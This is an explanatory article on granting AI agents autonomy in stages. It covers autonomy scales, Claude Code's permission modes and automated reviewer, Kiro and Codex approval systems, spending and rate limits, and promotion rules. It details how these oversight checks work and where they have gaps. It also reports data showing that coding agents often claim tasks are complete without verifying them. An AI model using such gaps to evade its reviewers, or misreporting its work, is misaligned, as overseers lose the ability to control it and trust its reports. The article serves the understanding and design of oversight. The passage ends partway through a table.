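# Granting autonomy to AI agents in stages: how the setting is gated, and why systems sometimes malfunction when they act alone

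## What is an autonomy setting?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, change files or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An autonomy setting controls which actions the agent may take without a person's approval. Many organisations install agents and robots with independent action switched off or tightly limited, and allow more of it as they gain confidence in the system. This practice relies on behaviour under supervision being a fair guide to behaviour without it, which it often is. But a system that worked well while someone checked each action can go wrong once the checking stops.

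Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Tools matter most for questions of permission, because a system without them can only give advice.

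Suppose a mail-order company asks an agent to clear out old customer records. The company is the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and sets what it may do. The employee who types the request is the user. The agent works by making tool calls, each of which is a request to take one action through a tool, such as a query that lists every customer without an order since 2019, or a command that deletes their records from the database. The job may take hundreds of tool calls. Most only read data, but a few delete records that can't be restored without a backup.

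The company might start by having the agent only report what it would delete. A month later it might allow deletions in batches, each with an employee's consent, and later still it might let the agent delete small batches alone. A stage is one position of the autonomy setting, held until the deployer raises or lowers it. A gate is a condition that must be met before a single action or a whole stage can go ahead. In this example, the employee's consent to a batch is a gate on an action, and requiring a month without one wrongly listed customer would be a gate on the next stage.

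### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels and name each one after the role that remains for the user. Applied to the customer records, the levels look like this:

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who decides | Who acts | The old customer records |
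|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | User | User, with the agent's help on request | The employee settles what "old" means and works through the database. The agent suggests a query, or runs one on instruction. |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Both, though the user can take over at any time | Both, in parallel | The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it. The agent looks for inactive accounts while the employee deals with customers who have open complaints. |
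| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Agent, after asking for the user's preferences | Agent | The agent asks which lapsed customers the sales team still wants to reach, revises its plan and does the work. |
| 4, approver | Agent | Agent, except where an action needs consent | Agent | The agent picks a cut-off date, draws up the list and asks for a "yes" before it deletes. |
| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | Agent | The agent deletes the records and writes a log. The employee can read the log or shut the agent down. |

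The step from consultant to approver is easy to underestimate. A level 3 agent might ask the employee which customers count as old, whereas a level 4 agent would only ask for approval to delete 12,400 records. The level 4 agent has already chosen the cut-off date, and an employee who looks only at the list may never notice that there was a choice to make. Feng and colleagues also point out that a level 4 agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need consent, but they leave open how it could do that reliably.

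At level 5, the observer cannot correct or redirect the agent and can only stop it with an emergency off-switch. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "autonomous", since an agent that runs all night but takes corrections in the morning is below level 5. A "user" is any person or AI system that issues the initial request, so an "approver" need not be human. A deployer who wants a human to approve deletions has to specify that separately.

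The levels are a vocabulary, and the paper that proposes them presents its worked examples as sketches that have not been tested by experiment. Other vocabularies use some of the same terms differently. In the scale above, the "consultant" is the person, but in a scale by Morris and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, it is the AI, which takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it.

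Numbered scales like this come from engineering research on remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how human operators and computers share control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Sheridan's ten-level scale runs from full human control at level 1 to a machine that acts without informing anyone at level 10. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises level 5 as requiring the user's approval and level 6 as giving the user a set time to veto. Feng and colleagues have no separate level for the timed veto, under which the agent would announce that deletion starts in an hour unless somebody objects. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions to automate as well as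 how far. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* lists the four stages of work in their analysis: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under that scheme, the mail-order company could automate the search for old records completely and the deletion hardly at all. Robotics contributed the idea that the level can change while the machine is running. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) called this adjustable autonomy in a NASA paper, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, and allowed a person, another system or the machine itself to make the change.

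### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision rather than a consequence of its ability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) at each of the five levels. Only the points at which the agent turns to its user change. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by requiring it to consult the user before every step, while a weak agent that only does simple calculations in the background can have high autonomy.

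*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), turns the same idea into a company procedure with two separate scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. An agent at A1 does one bounded task when a person invokes it, and at A2 it gives advice that people then carry out. At A3 it does multi-step work itself under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving each step, and at A5 the organisation sets policies and delegates the authority to decide. Reviewers rate capability first, and the rating caps the permission, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable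 for it. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

Both of the deployed systems that Zheng and colleagues describe run one level below their cap. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it can chain detection, diagnosis and repair toward a single goal, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data further down the line. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only advises, at A2, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. These are the company's accounts of its own decisions, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the framework to future work. The cases show that a large firm reasons this way, but not whether the lower setting prevented any accidents.

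Feng and colleagues want autonomy and capability to vary independently, while Zheng and colleagues let capability set a ceiling on autonomy, but the difference is small in practice. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose letting it attempt a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement each round until it succeeds often enough. This test finds the highest level the agent can sustain, which is close to a capability ceiling. The safest reading of the independence claim is that ability limits which levels will work, and somebody still has to choose among them.

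That choice can sensibly give a better model less freedom. Say the mail-order company has used a modest agent for two years. It runs one fixed query each night to mark inactive customers for removal, and an employee can unmark them. The company lets it run unattended. It then brings in a much stronger model that can read the structure of the whole database, find copies of the same customers in the billing system and the backup archive, and write its own deletion scripts. The new agent may well make fewer mistakes per step. But if it misreads "old", it could wipe out the invoices and backups along with the customer list, and nobody at the company has watched it work on those systems. The company can reasonably make the new agent wait for approval while the weaker one keeps working alone.

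The lower setting is justified because the new model has wider reach and no track record. If the company gave it exactly the old job, with the same fixed query and the same reversible marks, and it proved more accurate, its greater general ability would be a poor reason to restrict it.

### Access, approval and duration

"More autonomy" can mean that the agent reaches more systems, that it asks about fewer actions, or that it runs for longer before anyone checks on it. People who write about agents often fail to separate these, and any single number for autonomy combines them. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* summarises a long-running dispute over whether levels of autonomy are useful at all. The researcher Miller objects that levels reduce a many-sided relationship between person and machine to fewer dimensions, while Endsley defends their benefits.

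Access is what the agent can reach. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), Safin and Balta of the Bavarian research institute fortiss call this "agency" and grade it in five steps. At the first step, a model can only reason over the text in front of it. At the second, an agent has safe local tools, and at the third, it can read outside sources without changing them. At the fourth, it can write to outside systems in ways people can easily undo, and at the fifth, its writes are hard to undo. For the customer records, the top three steps are reading the customer table, marking a record as pending deletion, and deleting it for good. Safin and Balta stress that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it, so a permanent deletion is still permanent when an employee has approved it.

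Approval determines which actions the agent must ask about before it takes them. Most people have this part of the setting in mind, and the five user roles mostly describe it. Approval can vary while access stays the same, so two agents with the same rights over the customer table may differ only in whether they have to ask before each deletion. But Safin and Balta argue that a designer should set approval and access together, because the less often a person is there to catch an error, the more the designer has to restrict the agent's reach to what the model can handle alone. They only sketch this trade-off, without measurements, but it explains why an agent that scans new legislation all day and can only read its sources needs little supervision, while one that files contracts needs a lot.

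Duration is how long the agent runs unattended. Roboticists have long counted it as part of autonomy. Dorais and colleagues list it among four things that a "level of autonomy" can refer to, and observe that a rover needs more autonomy to function alone for a year than for a day. Duration multiplies the effect of whatever the agent may do without asking. For example, the records agent might be allowed to delete a batch of 50 records every ten minutes without approval. If its date filter is wrong and someone checks after the first batch, the company has lost at most 50 records it wanted to keep. If the agent runs unchecked for eight hours overnight, it deletes 48 batches, or 2,400 records, under the same access and approval rules.

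Deployers do not fully control duration, because it also depends on the work that users bring. In early 2026, Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in one turn. The median was about 45 seconds, according to figures quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. The longest turns had become somewhat shorter since mid-January, and Anthropic offered two likely reasons. The number of users had doubled, which brought in a wider mix of sessions, and people back from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves a weaker model or a stricter setting. A change in how long an agent runs unattended may therefore reflect a change in the tasks rather than in the deployer's trust or caution.

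When autonomy settings vary on several dimensions, it may be impossible to rank one above another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats one grant of authority as contained in another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension, in which case the wider grant permits every action that the narrower one does. This ordering is called partial because some pairs can't be compared. Suppose the company lets its agent delete records from the customer table without approval, for one hour at a time. Later it adds access to the billing system and lets the agent run all night, but requires approval for every deletion. The new setting is wider on access and duration but stricter on approval. Whether the agent has moved up a stage depends on which of these three dimensions the company's gate was meant to control.

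## How do current agent products decide which actions may run without approval?

Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, both agents for programmers, first check a proposed action against rules that people wrote in advance. If the rules don't settle the matter, a person or a second AI model decides. Anthropic documents the order of these checks in Claude Code and what happens when one fails. It calls the autonomy setting "permission mode". In auto mode, an automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides on proposed actions in place of the user.

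### One tool call in auto mode

Suppose a developer at the mail-order company asks Claude Code to "tidy up the old customer exports". The agent works in one folder on the developer's computer, the working directory, but the exports are in the company's cloud storage. The agent proposes a command that would delete several thousand files there. Claude Code puts this tool call through a fixed sequence of checks, and the first check that applies determines the outcome.

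The written rules come first. If the company's administrator has a deny rule for this command, the rule blocks it. An ask rule would show the command to the developer for approval, even though auto mode is on. An allow rule would normally let the command run at once, but auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands would then skip the reviewer. A narrow allow rule, such as one for a single test command, still works. Anthropic also offers a stricter option that suspends every allow rule for shell commands, which is slower because each command then waits for the reviewer.

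If no rule matches, Claude Code decides by the kind of action. The agent can read files, and edit those in the working directory, without review. Edits to "protected" files still go to the reviewer, because these files hold things like version history, start-up scripts and the agent's own configuration. So the agent could write a script to delete the exports without review, but it would need clearance to run it.

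Everything else goes to the reviewer, including the deletion command. When Claude Code sends the request itself, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the results of those tool calls so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the reviewer directly. As a result, the reviewer has less information than the agent. If the agent had listed the storage folder and found that half of the exports were from last week, the reviewer would see the request for a list but not its contents. Anthropic has closed this gap for commands that could discard unsaved programming work. Before such a command runs, Claude Code checks for unsaved work itself and passes the result to the reviewer.

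The reviewer then applies a long list of built-in rules written in ordinary prose. By default it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, so the command fails. It also blocks the agent from changing live systems, granting access rights, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outside destinations. It allows the agent to install software that the project already lists as required, and to delete jobs that the agent created earlier in the session.

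The developer's instructions also affect what the reviewer allows. The request to "tidy up" is too general to authorise a mass deletion. In Anthropic's example, the agent may force-push a shared branch if the developer tells it to, but not if the developer only says "clean up the repo". If the developer names the files and says to delete them, the reviewer can allow the command, and this approval covers only that action unless the developer extends it to later ones. A small set of "hard" rules applies whatever the user asks, and the built-in one covers sending data out of the organisation.

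A user can restrict the agent in the same way. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the review is finished. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

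### When the reviewer refuses, or doesn't answer

A blocked action doesn't end the task. The agent learns which rule blocked the action, and it usually either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The developer sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, after which the agent may try again.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either threshold. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on something the reviewer will not allow. The session threshold catches agents whose blocks are more spread out. For example, an agent blocked on every tenth action would never reach three in a row, but it would reach twenty after 200 actions.

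This safeguard works only if someone is present to answer a prompt. In an unattended run, Claude Code still blocks the action but lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

Anthropic has been moving the review of actions to its own servers, replacing the separate requests that Claude Code sends to a reviewer model. The agent gains no extra freedom when the server's review is missing. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it, and after ten such responses in a row it can end the agent's turn. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code normally falls back on its own requests to a reviewer model. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic withdrew that fallback for many sessions with usage reporting switched off. In those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user about the unchecked calls or refuses them, unless the user restores the older reviewer. If auto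 mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session opens in manual mode.

Helper agents, which Claude Code can start, are the one partial exception. The reviewer checks a helper's task before the helper begins, each action while it works, and its finished report. If the reviewer is unavailable to check the report, the main agent still receives it, with a note to verify the work before relying on it.

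Claude Code has a separate rule for deleting critical folders, such as the user's home folder or the root of the file system. In auto mode on a terminal, it shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions without asking. Unlike the timed veto on Sheridan's scale, this countdown treats silence as a refusal, which is safer for an agent that may be running while its user is asleep.

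### From approving each action to no checks

Auto is one of six modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out what each of them lets the agent do:

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | The user approves or refuses each action |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working directory | The user approves or refuses each action |
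| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the automated reviewer allows | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and file edits in the working directory | The automated reviewer allows or blocks each action |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user or administrator has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still lead to a prompt or a refusal |

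Plan mode is the closest of these to an observe mode. The agent studies the files, writes down what it would change, and waits. The user can edit the plan before accepting it. In the example, a plan might state that "old" means "older than two years", and the developer could correct that before the agent deletes anything.

Approving a plan also changes the stage. The approval prompt lets the user continue in auto mode or review each edit by hand, so one "yes" can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode. Manual review suits a developer who likes the plan but has doubts about the execution. In terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits during planning. The agent still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts anyway will run.

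In Claude Code's "Don't ask" mode, the agent runs alone but has very little freedom, because it refuses any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. The mode suits automated jobs where nobody is there to answer, such as running a set of tests after every change to a program.

The bypass mode removes both the user's approval and the reviewer, but deny rules still apply and ask rules still prompt the user. Anthropic tells users to reserve this mode for isolated machines where the agent can't damage anything of value, and Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility the first time they start an interactive session with it enabled. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed.

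That figure matters for judging automated review. Switching to auto mode gives the agent more autonomy if the developer used to read every command carefully, because it gives up human oversight, but less if the developer had turned all checks off, because it adds one.

### How the default moved

At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked before every file edit and shell command unless the user had changed the setting. On 24 March, Anthropic introduced automated review, called auto mode, as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). An administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. At the time, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the automated reviewer might let some risky actions through.

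Anthropic extended auto mode to the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). In early June, it let customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services opt in (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

Until 14 August, users had to choose auto mode. From that date, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in it unless the user or an administrator had set something else. Anthropic justified the change partly with evidence, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, that people approve nearly every approval prompt. It still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

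Enterprise customers followed about six weeks later. On 23 September, Claude Code sessions on Enterprise plans still started in manual mode. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and with every cloud provider. An enterprise that has not changed its settings therefore now gets automated review. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, though staff can switch to auto.

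The other Claude apps are on a separate timetable. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of them the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to early November, list neither change, so they don't show whether auto mode is now the default for Enterprise customers in those apps.

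In late September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some unattended Claude Code runs, including some through outside cloud providers, but a later version returned them to manual mode. Since no one is present to approve anything in these runs, Claude Code in manual mode refuses every action that needs approval, unless the deployer has approved it in advance or connected another way to answer approval requests. A deployer who wants the automated reviewer to decide has to select auto mode explicitly.

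Changing who approves actions also changed how long the agent works alone. In the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. A deployer who relaxes approval will usually also lengthen these unattended stretches without deciding to.

### Who can change the setting

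The user can change modes at any time with a key press or a menu, but the agent can't. Asking Claude in the chat to change its mode has no effect, and the reviewer treats an attempt by Claude to operate its own controls as tampering with oversight of the agent. Claude Code reserves the choice of mode for people, unlike the adjustable autonomy that Dorais and colleagues described.

An administrator can set a starting mode, such as manual mode, for the whole organisation, but staff can still switch to another. To prevent staff from using auto mode, the administrator has to disable it, which removes it from the menu and ends it in sessions that are already running. A similar setting disables bypass mode.

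Administrators and developers can also add to the reviewer's rules. By default the reviewer trusts only the working directory and the code repositories connected to it, so an administrator will usually add the company's own storage, websites and services, described in plain language as if for a new engineer. Developers can't delete the administrator's entries, but an exception they add can outweigh one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to use a centrally managed deny rule for anything that must never happen, because Claude Code applies it before the reviewer sees the action and no one else can override it.

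Settings files stored in a project folder are more restricted. They can start a session in manual or plan mode, but they can't select auto or bypass or change the reviewer's rules. Otherwise a developer who downloaded a stranger's project might also download a more permissive setting.

Three companies in Vorwerck's article combine these controls in similar ways. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the reviewer. One of them goes back to checking each item himself when the agent comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto stops using auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic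 picked these customers to promote the feature, so they are weak evidence of how most companies behave. In these examples, though, experienced users lower the agent's autonomy for particular kinds of work instead of keeping one setting for everything.

Nuro had also started building its own version before Anthropic released auto mode. Its prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90 per cent and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Claude Code's reviewer mostly lacks this option of referring doubtful cases to a human.

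### Kiro, Codex and Copilot

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a feature of Amazon's Kiro, released on 10 November 2026, that resembles auto mode. Kiro first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. A language model, currently one of Anthropic's, then reviews any action that the rules don't cover. Kiro runs the action if the model judges it safe, blocks it if the model judges it unsafe, and asks the user if the model can't decide. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro returns to approval prompts and explains why.

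When the reviewer is uncertain about an action, Claude Code blocks it and lets the agent decide whether to try something else or consult the user, while Kiro sends the decision directly to the user. Kiro's approach involves a person sooner, but it works only if uncertain cases are rare, since users would otherwise face constant prompts again.

Interruptions appear to be rare so far. Amazon staff tried the Kiro feature for two weeks before release, and Giri and Raina report figures from one week of that trial. Out of every 1,000 actions, rules settled about 700 and the model reviewed the other 300. Of those 300, Kiro let roughly 291 run without asking anyone, sent about 6 to the user and blocked fewer than 3. Half of the reviews took less than a second. The figures don't show whether the reviewer's decisions were right, because Giri and Raina don't say how many of the 291 actions a careful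 person would have stopped.

Kiro's "Approve for me" feature is off unless the user turns it on. Amazon offers it to paying users in two of its cloud regions. Where the feature or the model behind it isn't available yet, users keep their existing approval prompts. Giri and Raina don't describe what happens if the review fails in the middle of a task. Kiro also still has an older setting, "trust-all-tools", which runs everything without asking. In a one-week sample, 13.4 per cent of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version started with that setting on. Giri and Raina present "Approve for me" partly as an alternative for those users.

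OpenAI's Codex more sharply separates what an agent can reach from what it must ask about. According to the blog Flowhat (March 2026), Codex has one setting for approvals and another for its sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can touch. By default, the agent works inside the sandbox with restricted network access, and Codex asks the user when an action would cross that boundary. Most commands inside the sandbox need no review, so Codex relies less on a reviewer than Claude Code does. By July 2026, Codex also had modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Anthropic included both in a comparison with its own product, which it published in August, shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review.

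Claude Code and Kiro also offer sandboxes as a supplement. Giri and Raina note that their reviewer decides whether a command may start, but doesn't limit what the command can access while running. The mail-order company's reviewer might approve a clean-up script that contains a mistake, but a sandbox without network access would still keep the script away from the cloud storage.

In late August, GitHub (2026) let users of Copilot's command-line version choose a default permission mode, and gave enterprise administrators control over the agent's permission modes in the JetBrains programming tools.

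### Limits made of numbers

Some gates are numerical limits that need no reviewer or user to apply them. Companies that route Claude Code through Anthropic's gateway software can set a monthly spending limit for each developer, who can see how much of it is left. On 31 October 2026 Anthropic added shared budgets for groups, which apply in addition to each member's own limit. The desktop app also limits how many messages an agent session can send to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November.

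A limit on total actions restricts how much a long-running agent can do, while a rate limit restricts only how fast it can act. Claude Code used to allow 200 web searches per interactive session, after which the agent could not search again until someone started a new session. Anthropic replaced this with an allowance that refills at 100 searches an hour. Over eight hours, the refill can provide up to 800 searches, compared with 200 under the old limit. Users can change the refill rate or turn the refill off.

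Numerical limits are especially useful where the possible damage is financial. Suppose the mail-order company lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50 without approval. This prevents any single large mistake, but a thousand small ones could still cost £50,000. If the company also halts the agent once its refunds reach £1,000 in a day, it can lose no more than that per day, however badly the agent misunderstands its task. The company knows this maximum in advance, and the limit works even when no model is available to review the agent's actions. But the limit blocks justified refunds as well as mistaken ones. If a faulty product leads to £3,000 of justified claims in a day, the agent will stop after refunding £1,000.

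## What must an agent show to gain independence, and what makes it lose it?

In Claude Code and Kiro, people choose the autonomy setting, and the agent's record hardly affects it. The main exception is that approval prompts return after several blocked actions, which is a small, temporary demotion to a stage with less independence. Several proposals would tie the setting much more closely to the record, promoting an agent only after a period of good work and demoting it if its work got worse.

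### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most explicit rule. Weber and Taneja, who work at a company called Pheo, want agents to learn one particular professional's methods. Their agent has a separate stage of autonomy for each skill. At the mail-order company, an agent might answer delivery complaints alone while an employee still checks every refund it proposes, because good answers to complaints are weak evidence that it handles refunds well.

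Each skill starts in an observe mode, where the agent watches people work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can move the skill to a "sandbox" stage, where a supervisor reviews every draft the agent writes. In the next stage, the agent prepares output for real use, and a person approves each item before it takes effect. In the last stage, the agent works alone under automatic monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

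The two later promotions depend on a formula. Weber and Taneja divide the agent's output for one skill into windows of equal size, and calculate the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The formula combines four conditions:

- C1: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2: the correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
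- Q1: a large enough share of the outputs reach a minimum quality score.
- H: a person has authorised the promotion, and the system has a record of it.

The agent moves up if and only if C1, C2 and H hold, along with Q1 wherever the deployer has a validated way to score quality. Suppose the mail-order company uses windows of 100 replies and a limit of 5 per cent. Employees correct 12 replies in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4. The latest rate of 4 per cent is under the limit and below the 12 per cent of three windows earlier, so the agent meets C1 and C2, but a manager still has to sign. These numbers are illustrative, since Weber and Taneja don't set a window size or a limit.

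Taken literally, C1 would hold back the best agents. If employees corrected none of an agent's replies in the first window and none in the fourth, its correction rate hasn't fallen, so it can't move up. A deployer using the formula would probably want to change C1 to "no higher than before" for agents with very low rates.

The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate rises above a second limit, or when new requests look too unfamiliar. To regain the stage, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion, because a mistaken promotion could lose the company's customer records, while a mistaken demotion only wastes some employee time.

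A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally giving them test cases. The problem gets worse at the last stage, where employees don't review every output. A bad reply that nobody opens counts as uncorrected, so the correction rate can fall while quality stays the same or drops. Demotion from that stage therefore relies mostly on automatic checks.

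Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot that tested the quality scores but not the promotion rule. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another graded the answers on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the agent had structured material on the professional's methods. On a new topic, the average was still 0.930, but the grade for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. A different way of generating answers raised that grade to 0.905. The average barely reflected the weak grade, which is a reason to track several qualities separately. However, the pilot had no human ratings or confidence intervals.

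### Scores, proof and signatures

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a broader measure than corrections. In its *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, each agent has a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, efficiency 15 per cent, and safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each. Every new agent, however well it did in tests, starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read. In the top tier, which starts at 91 points, an agent has full access and people audit its work afterwards.

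An agent moves up a tier only if its score stays above the entry threshold for the whole window, but it moves down as soon as its score drops below its current tier's floor. Each tier's entry threshold is five points above its floor. For example, an agent needs 76 points to enter the "trusted" tier and stays there until it drops below 71. Without this gap, an agent scoring around 71 would keep gaining and losing permissions.

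AWS sets a separate minimum for safety and demotes any agent that falls below it. Without that minimum, an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80 overall and count as trusted. If human operators reject 30 per cent of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score can't exceed 70. However, AWS's promotion rules don't include a human sign-off, and AWS reports no results from using the design.

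Khan and K S (2026), both at Intel, focus in *Soei* on whether the agent's reports are true. They treat "done" as a claim that needs independent proof, such as a test that ran after the last edit. They propose five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. At the middle level, an agent could hand back work without approval of each step, as long as every claim of completion has proof or carries a warning. One level higher, at least 95 per cent of its claims would need proof.

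Current practice is far from that target in Khan and K S's own data. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and only 136 of them (42.2 per cent) had any check between the edit and the claim. They also estimate that 23.4 per cent of editing episodes ended with no check after the last edit. Their prototype can't yet tell whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. They say the higher levels can't work until this is fixed.

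The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, puts more weight on who is responsible. The deployer fills in an authorisation profile for each agent in each workflow. The profile lists which actions the agent may take freely, which it may take only under certain conditions and which it may never take. It also sets out the evidence needed for release and for any later expansion. The deployment owner and a named risk owner must both sign before the agent goes live, and any expansion needs new evidence and signatures. The evidence must cover usefulness as well as safety, since an agent that never does harm may still cost more than it saves.

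The Forum leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, with stricter ones where the risk is higher. It based the profile on workshops and interviews and doesn't report a trial.

| Proposal | What each stage covers | What moves the agent up | What moves it down | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Falling and low correction rate, quality score, human authorisation | High correction rate or unfamiliar requests, automatically | Small pilot of the quality scores only |
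| AWS | One agent | Score above the threshold over 50 actions | Score below the tier's floor or low safety, automatically | No results reported |
| Khan and K S | One class of task | Proof for claims of completion, no leaked passwords or keys | Worse results in repeated tests or live work, automatically | Measurements of one developer's sessions, but no trial of the levels |
| World Economic Forum | One agent in one workflow | Evidence set by risk, signatures from named owners | Review after incidents, drift or changes | No trial reported |

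No one has shown that any of these rules produces fewer accidents than a manager's judgement would. The best evidence is for the problem they address, which is that agents often report work as finished without checking it.

### Autonomy certificates

In all four proposals, the deployer judges its own agent. Feng and colleagues, who named their five levels after the user's role, propose that an outside body do this instead. It would issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document giving the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

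The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out the evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level of autonomy. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent behaved as described, it would get the certificate. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and resubmit.

Such a certificate would limit the agent's independence but wouldn't guarantee the quality of its work. With a level 4 certificate, the records agent would ask before consequential deletions, but it could still choose a bad cut-off date. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user only has to click "approve". A certificate could still support a wider argument that an agent is safe, for example by showing that it will consult someone before high-stakes steps.

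The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for finding an agent's level doesn't quite fit this purpose, because an agent that could do every task alone would be rated level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask for consent each time. An issuer would need to test whether the agent stops and asks, including when it could finish without asking.

The certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then repeat the procedure, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor changes. Many deployers rent their models from another company, so they would need to know when that company updates the model.

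### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its trials, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. The table applies this bound to an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

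| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
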